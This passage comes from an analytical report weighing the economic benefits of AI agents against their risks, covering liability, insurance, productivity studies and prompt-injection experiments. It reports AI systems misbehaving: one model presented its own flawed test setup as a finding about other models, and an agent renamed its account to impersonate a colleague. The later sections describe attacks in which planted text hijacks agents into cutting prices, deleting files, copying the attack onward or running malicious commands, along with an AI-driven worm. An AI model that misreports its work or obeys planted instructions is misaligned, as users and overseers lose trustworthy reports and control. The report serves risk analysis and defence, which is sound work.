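With λ = 2.5 in the formula, the best outcome for society is deployment of 0.53 and defence of 0.65, which is worth 0.14. Some deployment is worthwhile, but only about half as much as the firm chooses.

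The answer depends on how much outsiders lose. If their losses are less than a quarter of the firm's, society gains even from the deployment the firm chooses. Between a quarter and about 56%, the firm's choice does more harm than good, but society would gain from a smaller and better-defended deployment. Above about 56%, society does best with no deployment. Someone could therefore agree with Whittaker that the risks of agents, as companies now deploy them, outweigh the uses, and still reject a ban.

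### Users, agent makers and platforms

The firm in Choi's model deploys AI in its own business, whereas a consumer's agent often works inside an account on someone else's platform, such as a shop or a messaging service. The platform may want to keep the agent out, and in *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether it gets access. In their model, a user, an agent maker and a platform each invest in making the agent useful, then bargain over the gains. The model divides the gains using the Shapley value, which gives each party a share according to what it adds, on average, to the groups it could join.

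If the platform can refuse any agent, it can wait until an agent maker has spent a year adapting its product to the platform's site and then demand a large share of the proceeds. Agent makers expect this, so they invest less. If users have the right to bring any agent they like, the agent maker is in a stronger position, but it has too little reason to make the agent safe because it pays for safety improvements itself and receives only a third of the benefit.

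Even a third may be too high, because Zhang and Xu subtract harm to third parties from the gains that the three bargain over, as if the three would bear it. A stranger whose messages an agent leaks isn't part of the bargain, and without a liability rule the three can ignore the stranger's loss.

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise they call certified delegation. A platform would have to admit any agent that met a published safety standard, acted with the user's permission and stayed within the user's own rights, but it could refuse all others. In their numerical example, the best possible outcome is worth 10.90, compared with 8.78 under platform control, 8.99 under user control and 9.86 under certified delegation.

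These figures are little help in judging whether agents are too dangerous, because Zhang and Xu assume that the danger is small. Expected harm in the example can't exceed 0.15, even if the agent maker invests nothing. Almost all of the gain from certification comes from better agents rather than from preventing harm. Zhang and Xu also assume that the same investment makes an agent both more capable and safer, whereas in Choi's model more capable AI does more damage when compromised.

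When Zhang and Xu raised the maximum harm to 0.5 and assumed that only 15% of the agent maker's investment went to security under user control, the comparison became much closer, with user control doing better in 54% of cases and platform control in 46%. User control was more attractive where the agent contributed much of the value, and platform control where the platform did.

A shopping agent mostly handles its user's own choices, though the shop may lose advertising revenue or find fraud harder to detect. An agent in a messaging app reads what other people wrote, so Zhang and Xu would require stronger safeguards for it. By the same reasoning, Signal has a stronger case for keeping agents out of private chats than a shop has for blocking an agent that compares prices.

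Certification works only if the certifier is honest and competent. Anderson found that sellers who paid for security evaluations of their own products had an incentive to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. A platform that certified agents itself would be biased toward being too strict, particularly if it sold a rival agent. Zhang and Xu consider independent certifiers under public supervision a better choice in that case. In their example, the best standard is stricter than an agent maker would meet voluntarily, so the maker might need subsidies or other incentives to meet it.

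### Liability and insurance

The most direct remedy for an external cost is to make the deployer pay it. In the example with λ = 2.5, a firm that had to compensate outsiders in full would choose the levels of deployment and defence that are best for society, and a regulator would not have to calculate either. The table compares this rule with others applied to the same firm.

| Rule | Deployment | Defence | Firm's gain before compensation | Outsiders' loss | Gain to society |
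|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Defence standard | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Cap on deployment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Compensation for half of outsiders' losses | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Full compensation | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The defence standard requires the firm to spend as much on defending each unit of deployment as would be best for society. It achieves little here because the firm still deploys almost as much as before. Standards work better in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model last updated in 2024. Clients in that model can't observe what a firm spends on security, so firms spend too little. Either a minimum standard or a rule shifting losses from clients to firms fully corrects the underspending. The results differ because Choi's firm also decides how much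 risky activity to undertake.

A cap does nearly as well as full compensation, but only if the regulator knows where to set it. Compensating victims for half of their losses achieves over three-quarters of the possible gain. So liability can be useful even if many victims can't prove who was responsible and never recover their losses.

Several companies may each be in a position to prevent the same loss. The developer of a model can train the model to resist planted instructions, the agent's maker can restrict its tools, and the deployer can limit its access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the legal economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that escapes liability will invest too little in doing so. The study argues that current law assigns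 liability badly, because a person who approves an agent's final step may be liable when the designer of the faulty memory system behind that step is not. The companies can divide the cost by contract, but their contracts don't compensate outsiders.

Zhang and Xu propose assigning responsibility according to what each party controls. The agent maker would be responsible for actions beyond the user's permission and for missing logs, the user for deliberately authorizing a malicious agent, and the platform for its own careless security.

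One objection is that liability makes deployers too cautious. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade and hold assets on a blockchain, warns that people who are fully liable for their agents will control them tightly and limit their potential. In the worked example, liability cuts deployment almost in half, but the uses it eliminates cost outsiders more than they earn for the firm. The objection is stronger when courts award damages greater than the actual harm or hold a firm responsible for something it couldn't have prevented.

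Liability also fails when the firm can't pay. A small company whose agent leaks a million people's records may go bankrupt and leave most victims with nothing. Since the company can't lose more than it owns, it also has less reason to avoid a disaster. Mandatory insurance would provide money for victims. *The Agent Economy* describes a system in which every agent carries insurance, with premiums based on its reputation, safety certificates and past performance. It also suggests that agents put up cryptocurrency as collateral. Collateral is simple to collect, but it covers losses only up to the amount deposited.

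Insurance can't replace liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for AI developers, points out that insurers can regulate an activity only as far as the law makes someone liable for it. If a firm owes nothing to the strangers whose data its agent leaks, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to demand precautions.

The premium also has to depend on how the firm behaves. Suppose the firm in the example pays a flat premium of 0.5 to cover the outsiders' losses. If it deploys at all, its best choice is still α = 1, because deploying less doesn't lower the premium. The outsiders receive compensation, but the gain to society is still zero. A premium that varied with the expected losses would lead the firm to choose α = 0.53, as full liability does.

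Setting such a premium requires data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate insured losses from an agent's recorded behavior, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose. Cyber insurers have data on few past incidents, and their customers' losses may come all at once. Car accidents are mostly unrelated, so an insurer that covers many drivers can expect a fairly steady number of claims, whereas thousands of firms that use the same agent could all make claims in the same week.

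### Testing the assumptions

Choi's paradox depends on firms giving agents more access as the agents become more capable. Choi presents this as true of some firms, and cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave agents more privileges than necessary. That suggests many firms are careless about access, but not that they give more access to better models. Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset records how access and capability change together.

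A firm can also adopt a system with a higher θ without giving it more access. Suppose the firm with λ = 2 buys the system with θ = 2 but gives it only the access it would have given a system with θ = 1. If this costs nothing and the new system remains just as useful, the firm's best deployment rises from 1.00 to 2.17, and its profit from 0.50 to 2.36. Outsiders' losses also rise, from 0.50 to 0.77, because the firm uses so much more AI. The net gain to society is still 1.59, far more than under any rule in the table. In practice, restricting access would cost something and make the system less useful, but these drawbacks would have to be large before the restriction stopped being worthwhile. Rising losses alone therefore don't prove that agents have become worse for society on balance.

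Choi assumes that a firm can reduce the chance of a compromise as far as it likes by spending enough on defence, but David C of the NCSC doubts that prompt injection can be fully fixed. If spending on defence had no effect, the best deployment for the firm with λ = 2 and θ = 2 would be zero, which strengthens the case for limiting access.

In the model, attackers don't react to anything the firm does. Real attackers may concentrate on the most widely used agents, which would make each firm's deployment riskier for the others. The worked example also treats outsiders' losses as a fixed fraction of the firm's. Systemic risk doesn't fit this assumption, because one more firm using a popular agent may add little to the expected loss in an ordinary year but a lot to the damage in a disastrous one.

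Choi counts outsiders' losses but not their benefits, such as lower prices or the repair of flaws that agents find in shared software. If outsiders in the worked example gained 0.5 from each unit of deployment, the best deployment for society would be 1.03, almost exactly what the firm chooses. A rule that charged the firm for harm to outsiders without crediting it for the benefits would then reduce deployment too much. Choi also leaves out the possibility that AI improves a firm's own defences.

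The largest gap is that nobody has a real-world estimate of λ. Choi's illustration uses IBM's 2024 figures for the cost of a data breach. It sets λ to 1 for the global average of $4.88 million and scales each industry in proportion, giving 0.71 for retail, 1.25 for financial services and 2.00 for healthcare. The figures rank industries by breach cost but don't compare those costs with the value of using AI. If Choi had set the average at 0.5, healthcare would be at 1.00 and the paradox would disappear from every industry in the illustration.

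The outsiders' losses in the illustration are assumptions too, ranging from 30% of the firm's loss in retail to 150% in healthcare. With these numbers, a regulator who could control only deployment would reduce it from 2.62 to 2.26 in retail and ban it in healthcare. If outsiders' losses in healthcare were 20% of the firm's, the regulator would allow a deployment of 0.60 under the same formula.

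## Experiments and field studies on the benefits

In Choi's model, the firm knows the value of an agent's work. Researchers have tried to measure that value, most thoroughly in software development, where every change to a program leaves a dated record.

### Software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main version. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its gains are probably closer to an upper bound than to the industry average.

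The average active developer's output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

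The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers added features and bug fixes faster than routine maintenance, so they don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, so a bank with decades-old software might gain much less than this company did.

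Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, also rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised output by 46%, it accounted for about 14 of a developer's 44 monthly pull requests, at a cost of roughly $61 each, excluding people's time. That is cheap if each one saves a developer several hours of work, but a pull request has no value until somebody uses the result.

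In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra work turns into finished software. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows activity after developers adopted each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

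| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks because each stage also needs human work that AI has sped up less, such as deciding what to build, checking the code and judging whether the program is ready. A team that used to write and review 10 changes a week might now write 28 with agents, but if its reviewers can check only 13, it can release only 30% more.

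Demirer and colleagues express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with both inputs starting at 1 and given equal weight for illustration, the formula is

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the effective human effort. Raising C to 2.8 increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would increase it by only 26%. If people also became 50% more productive at their part (H = 1.5), the gain would jump from 24% to 80%.

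Firms that want more from their agents therefore have a strong incentive to speed up human review, which is also a safeguard. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring about obvious faults but less so about unnoticed security flaws.

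More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps do not attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them. The figures also exclude programs that companies write for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit.

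Neither study assigned AI tools at random, so developers who gained the most may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, avoided this problem in its trials by randomly choosing whether a developer could use AI on each task (METR, 2026). In the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

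A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable because between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

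### Other office work

Software may suit agents unusually well, because people can run a program to see if it works. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which is harder to check. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees.

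*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

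A newer round in November had the same overall result. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

These scores don't translate directly into time saved. If an employee would need three hours to write a report but can correct an agent's draft in one, the agent saves two hours even though its draft failed the test. But if the draft contains a mistake like Astra's, finding it may take longer than writing the report from scratch. The test also understates the benefits of agents because it leaves out work they can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

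The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. It tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. In the first results, which Scale AI published, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Poor quality was a problem in 45.6% of the failures, and missing or unusable files in 35.7%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since reported that the newest models complete substantially more of the projects.

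The evidence from customer service is mostly about tools that came before agents. Demirer and colleagues reviewed research on customer support, law, consulting, writing and other work, and put most productivity gains from generative AI at 15–50%. But most of these studies tested autocomplete or chatbots. If a chatbot already helps a support worker answer 20% more customers and the firm replaces it with an agent, the agent's benefit is only the additional gain from letting software issue refunds or change bookings itself. Those are also the tasks that require access to customers' accounts.

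Workers seem to find AI good enough for some jobs they used to give to other people. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, in which one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. This is evidence that AI is replacing some paid help, though people may accept worse work if it is fast and nearly free.

### Do errors accumulate?

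Whittaker calculates that an agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes 30 steps only 21% of the time, which is one possible explanation for why agents do worse on longer projects. The calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, so it is less realistic the more often agents notice and repair their mistakes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the source of each failure in 95 failed runs of six older multi-agent systems. The first serious error typically came less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' records contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fixed it.

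In another reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. The run ended with no code copied and the account still renamed. Restarting the agent would not have restored the original name.

These findings support Whittaker's view that errors persist, but they can't show how often agents recover, because a sample of failed runs leaves out any run in which an agent repaired its mistake and finished the job. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) instead examined successful runs on 36 tasks by agents that worked through a computer's command line. In 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on the agent's training, the agent made an error, diagnosed it and repaired it. Whittaker's formula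 would have counted all the runs with repaired errors as failures.

An agent's recovery from a mistake seems to depend largely on whether something outside the model reveals it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They did worse at remembering details over a long task when no error message prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents seldom recovered from their first mistake and rarely detected it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

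The argument about accumulating errors is weaker for software than for the consumer errands Whittaker had in mind, because a coding agent gets outside feedback whenever a test fails. An agent that books a hotel for the wrong weekend may get only a confirmation that the booking went through.

METR's time horizons measure success on whole tasks, so they already include recovery. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the 50% horizon would have reached about eight hours by December 2026, 22 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's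 release. The strongest current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These figures are hard to reconcile with an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error. Its chance of success would fall to about 50% after 14 steps. If an agent needs 100 steps for a task that takes a person an hour, and completes the task half the time, it must get through each step about 99.3% of the time, counting errors it repairs as successes.

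But Whittaker's argument still broadly holds. Suppose that for each minute a task would take a human, an agent has the same chance of making an error it never repairs. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). For a 50% horizon of 55 minutes, this formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes, close to METR's 20. For an eight-hour horizon, it predicts 95% success on tasks of about 36 minutes and 99% success on tasks of about seven minutes. Two figures for one old model are a weak test of the formula, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Still, an agent that can often complete a day's programming may not be reliable enough to spend someone's money without checking.

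### Shopping, booking and other errands

None of the studies above tested ordinary shopping, travel booking or personal email, which are closer to what Whittaker dismissed as "yawn-inducing conveniences". Meta's usage figures for Muse don't show whether people saved time, paid less or bought things they were glad to have.

OpenAI's claims are more about what its agents can do than how much they help. It says GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms and organize a calendar, and reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, at an estimated 40 minutes per task. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is no problem if the user can do something else in the meantime, but if they have to watch the agent for mistakes or keep returning to approve its actions, filling out most forms by hand would be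 quicker.

A purchase isn't a benefit in itself, because the customer might have bought the same thing anyway. If an agent finds a $200 coat for $180, the shopper saves $20, but the seller who would have sold it for $200 loses revenue. Society gains to the extent that the agent saves time, finds a coat that suits the shopper better, or pushes sellers to lower their costs.

Even an agent that saves someone only ten minutes a week provides a benefit worth $130 a year if that person values the time at $15 an hour. For 10 million people, that would be $1.3 billion. The invented figures for prompt injection earlier in this report ranged from 7 cents to $730 per user per year, so $130 could easily exceed the losses or fall well short of them. If a chatbot or an ordinary shopping site would already have saved eight of the ten minutes, the agent itself would add only $26.

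A randomized trial could give agents to some people and ordinary chatbots to others, then compare the time they spent, the prices they paid and the mistakes they had to correct. Researchers could also ask users how much money they would accept to give up their agent for a month, then carry out the exchange with some of them. The $20 monthly price of OpenAI's cheaper plan with Dots is a poor measure of the agent's value to users, because it also covers the rest of ChatGPT.

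An average across all users would hide the benefit to some disabled people. An agent might let someone who can't use a mouse or see the screen well renew a prescription or pay a bill without help. Without one, they may have to give a relative or carer the password to their bank account, which is also risky. Whittaker's description of consumer uses doesn't fit such a person well, even if it is fair to most people who have an agent order their groceries.

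### Costs and benefits outside the measurements

A study that measures only one person's output can miss the time other people spend checking it. If an agent saves a developer three hours but adds an hour of review for a colleague, the net gain is two hours. Skipping the review makes the gain look larger but leaves more errors to fix later.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. Among contributors the study classes as "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were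 in use, and later fell below 30%. Agents may have reduced review, but some of these contributors were probably getting little of it beforehand.

Some drawbacks also appear only after a study has ended. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that code written by agents changes more over time than code written by people. Some of those changes may be improvements, but others are repairs, which reduce the original saving.

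Losses to outsiders are even harder to see in these data. The company in He and colleagues' study would record a reversed change if a developer noticed that new code had broken something. But if the code exposed customers' addresses to a thief, the output figures would reflect this only if someone discovered the leak and reversed the change. The data also omit benefits to outsiders, such as repairs to shared software.

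Competition can also move the benefits to people the studies don't observe. Suppose agents save each of several accounting firms $10,000 a year, and competition forces them to cut their fees by the same amount. A study of profits would find no benefit, although each firm's clients would together save $10,000 a year. In other markets, a company's gain may come at a rival's expense. A new app can earn money for its developer mainly by drawing users away from a similar one, which would fit the finding that more apps have not led to more total use.

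The clients who pay lower fees may also be the people whose records an agent could leak. If so, the lower fees at least partly compensate them for a risk they may not know about. Someone else whose name and address appear in a client's files bears the risk without getting the lower fee.

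## Experiments that attack agents

The risk to people like these depends partly on how often attackers can hijack an agent. Researchers measure this by giving an agent an ordinary task, such as summarizing a mailbox, planting an instruction in one of the emails, and counting how often the agent follows it.

The same results can produce very different attack success rates. Suppose testers attack ten scenarios 15 times each and succeed three times, always in the same scenario. They could report a rate of 2%, because 3 of the 150 attempts worked, or 10%, because an attack succeeded within 15 attempts in one of the ten scenarios. The first rate is more useful for estimating losses across millions of users, and the second for judging the danger to someone whom an attacker keeps targeting.

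The rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts. Some tests use a fixed list of attacks, which makes models easy to compare, but a developer can train a model to resist attacks like those on the list. In other tests, an adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the agent responds.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes an AI model it trained as an adaptive attacker. OpenAI tested it on an older model, GPT-5.1, in a replica of a test arena by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition in hijacking agents. Human attackers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Both attacked the same model, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

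GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Criminals who can get their own copy of a popular agent could practice the same way, so the victim might see only the attempt that works.

### Success rates in 2026

The table gives the success rates of indirect attacks on six models released in 2026. These attacks arrive in material such as web pages and emails rather than in the user's request.

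| Model | Per attempt, OpenAI's automated attacks | Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not reported | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not reported | 2.0% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report OpenAI published with Astra on September 3. OpenAI added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the card on September 22, but showed their results for indirect attacks only in a chart. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) took the numbers from an analysis of the card by the blog CellCog. The Claude figures are Anthropic's, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

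Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol looks much larger in OpenAI's own test than in one by Gray Swan, a security company. OpenAI's attacker succeeded about an eighteenth as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks succeeded about a third as often. The different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks from the GPT-Red family, then tested it with the same family. Gray Swan's test is therefore better evidence about attackers who use other methods, but its attacks come from contests held before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra.

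Other developers' models may be easier to hijack. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a public results table, lists five models from May 2026 with attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have replaced most of these at the top of the market, but a company may keep an agent running on an old model for years.

A model's resistance to attack can also depend on the task. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test that allowed 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer by looking at the screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

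The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios of a recent test. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their shared model as the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark.

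OpenAI tested Dots more heavily because they read new email without waiting for a request. In each of 100 simulated runs, a Dot received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another 100 runs, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email based on the Dot's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed. Each attempt built on the one before, so the attempts were not independent. If they had been, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.11%. In the first experiment, seeing dozens of suspicious emails may also have made a Dot more likely to resist later attacks.

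Human testers found weaknesses in Dots. OpenAI says the attacks usually needed considerable preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several channels. OpenAI changed the rules on when Dots must ask for approval, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It released the product while still working on known vulnerabilities.

### Small rates and repeated attempts

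A small failure rate can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For GPT-6 Sol, *p* is 0.0287, so the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 24 attempts and 95% after 100. For Astra, *p* is 0.0021, so the chance is 19% after 100 attempts and reaches 50% after about 330.

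In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The results are closer to what would happen if 37% of scenarios were immune and each attempt in the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, which would give 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other patterns could also fit these three numbers, but persistence clearly helps an attacker less where the task and tools leave no opening.

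The results of attacks on different people's agents are related too. Suppose 1,000 agents running the same model each read one attack. If every attack is different and 2.87% work, about 29 agents are compromised. If all 1,000 read the same text, and that text works either on every copy or on none, the average is still about 29, but there is about a 97% chance that no agents are compromised and a 3% chance that all of them are. Real cases will lie between these two, because the agents' tasks and permissions differ.

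Attackers also spread their attempts unevenly. Most web pages contain no attack, so an ordinary user's agent might take years to encounter 100 attacks. A company's support agent reads whatever strangers send it, and someone who wants the company's records could send 100 malicious messages in a day. The company can make that many attempts less likely by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message.

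### Attacks that copy themselves

Hijacked agents could also pass attacks on to other agents, as the Morris II worm did. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a post that GPT-Red had found planted text that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task and copy the text into its own output, such as an email or a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one example in which the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file.

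All of these examples used simulated tools. The email and file examples used research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and an example in the messaging service Slack used GPT-5.5. OpenAI showed one agent reproducing the text, but did not show the text spreading through a chain of agents.

A chain of hijackings would grow only if each hijacked agent led, on average, to more than one further hijacking. Suppose a hijacked agent's messages reach 20 other agents and 2.87% of them obey. Each hijacking then leads to 0.57 more, and the outbreak dies out after two or three agents on average. If the messages reached 50 agents, each hijacking would lead to 1.4 more and the outbreak would grow. However, text that has already fooled one copy of a model is more likely than average to fool the next. If 20% obeyed, the outbreak would grow even if each agent's messages reached only six others. Training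 that lowers the success rate can therefore stop an outbreak, and so can a rule that limits how many people an agent may write to without approval.

A self-copying attack can also work without anyone else's agent. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks relied on. This one used a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it. It ran the model on the graphics processors of machines it had taken over, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

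The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues give the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after its model was trained, using the published warnings about them.

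The network was an easy target in one respect, because Guan and colleagues had deliberately put common weaknesses in the machines. The experiment can't show how far the worm would spread on a network whose owner had fixed those weaknesses. But the researchers also chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, which a criminal would probably add.

The worm is a weaker argument against ordinary agents than the self-copying text, because it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A ban on shopping or coding agents would not stop it. The worm does show that criminals could use agents to attack machines whose owners have never used an agent. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting it to find and repair weaknesses, which could help those same owners.

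### Agents that inspect untrusted code

Security teams already use agents to look for flaws in other people's software, which the agents have to read. In an experiment called "Friendly Fire", Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted code for security problems. Instructions planted in the material made an agent run malicious commands on the user's computer, and the agents' existing safeguards did not prevent it.

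A proof of concept like this shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. It matters because someone checking suspicious code is more likely than most users to be dealing with an attacker, and may run the check on a machine that holds passwords and company files.

AI Now concludes that organizations should not use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, but the experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. A team could run the agent on a disposable computer with no passwords or internet access, where malicious commands could do little damage. Planted text might still cause the agent to report that dangerous code is safe. A false report does less harm if a person or another tool also checks the code, but then the agent saves less work.

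### Defences and what they cost

**Training.** OpenAI trains its models against attacks that GPT-Red generates, rewarding the attacker for causing a failure and the model for resisting while still finishing its task. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in unjustified refusals. That would make training the defence that burdens users least, but it doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

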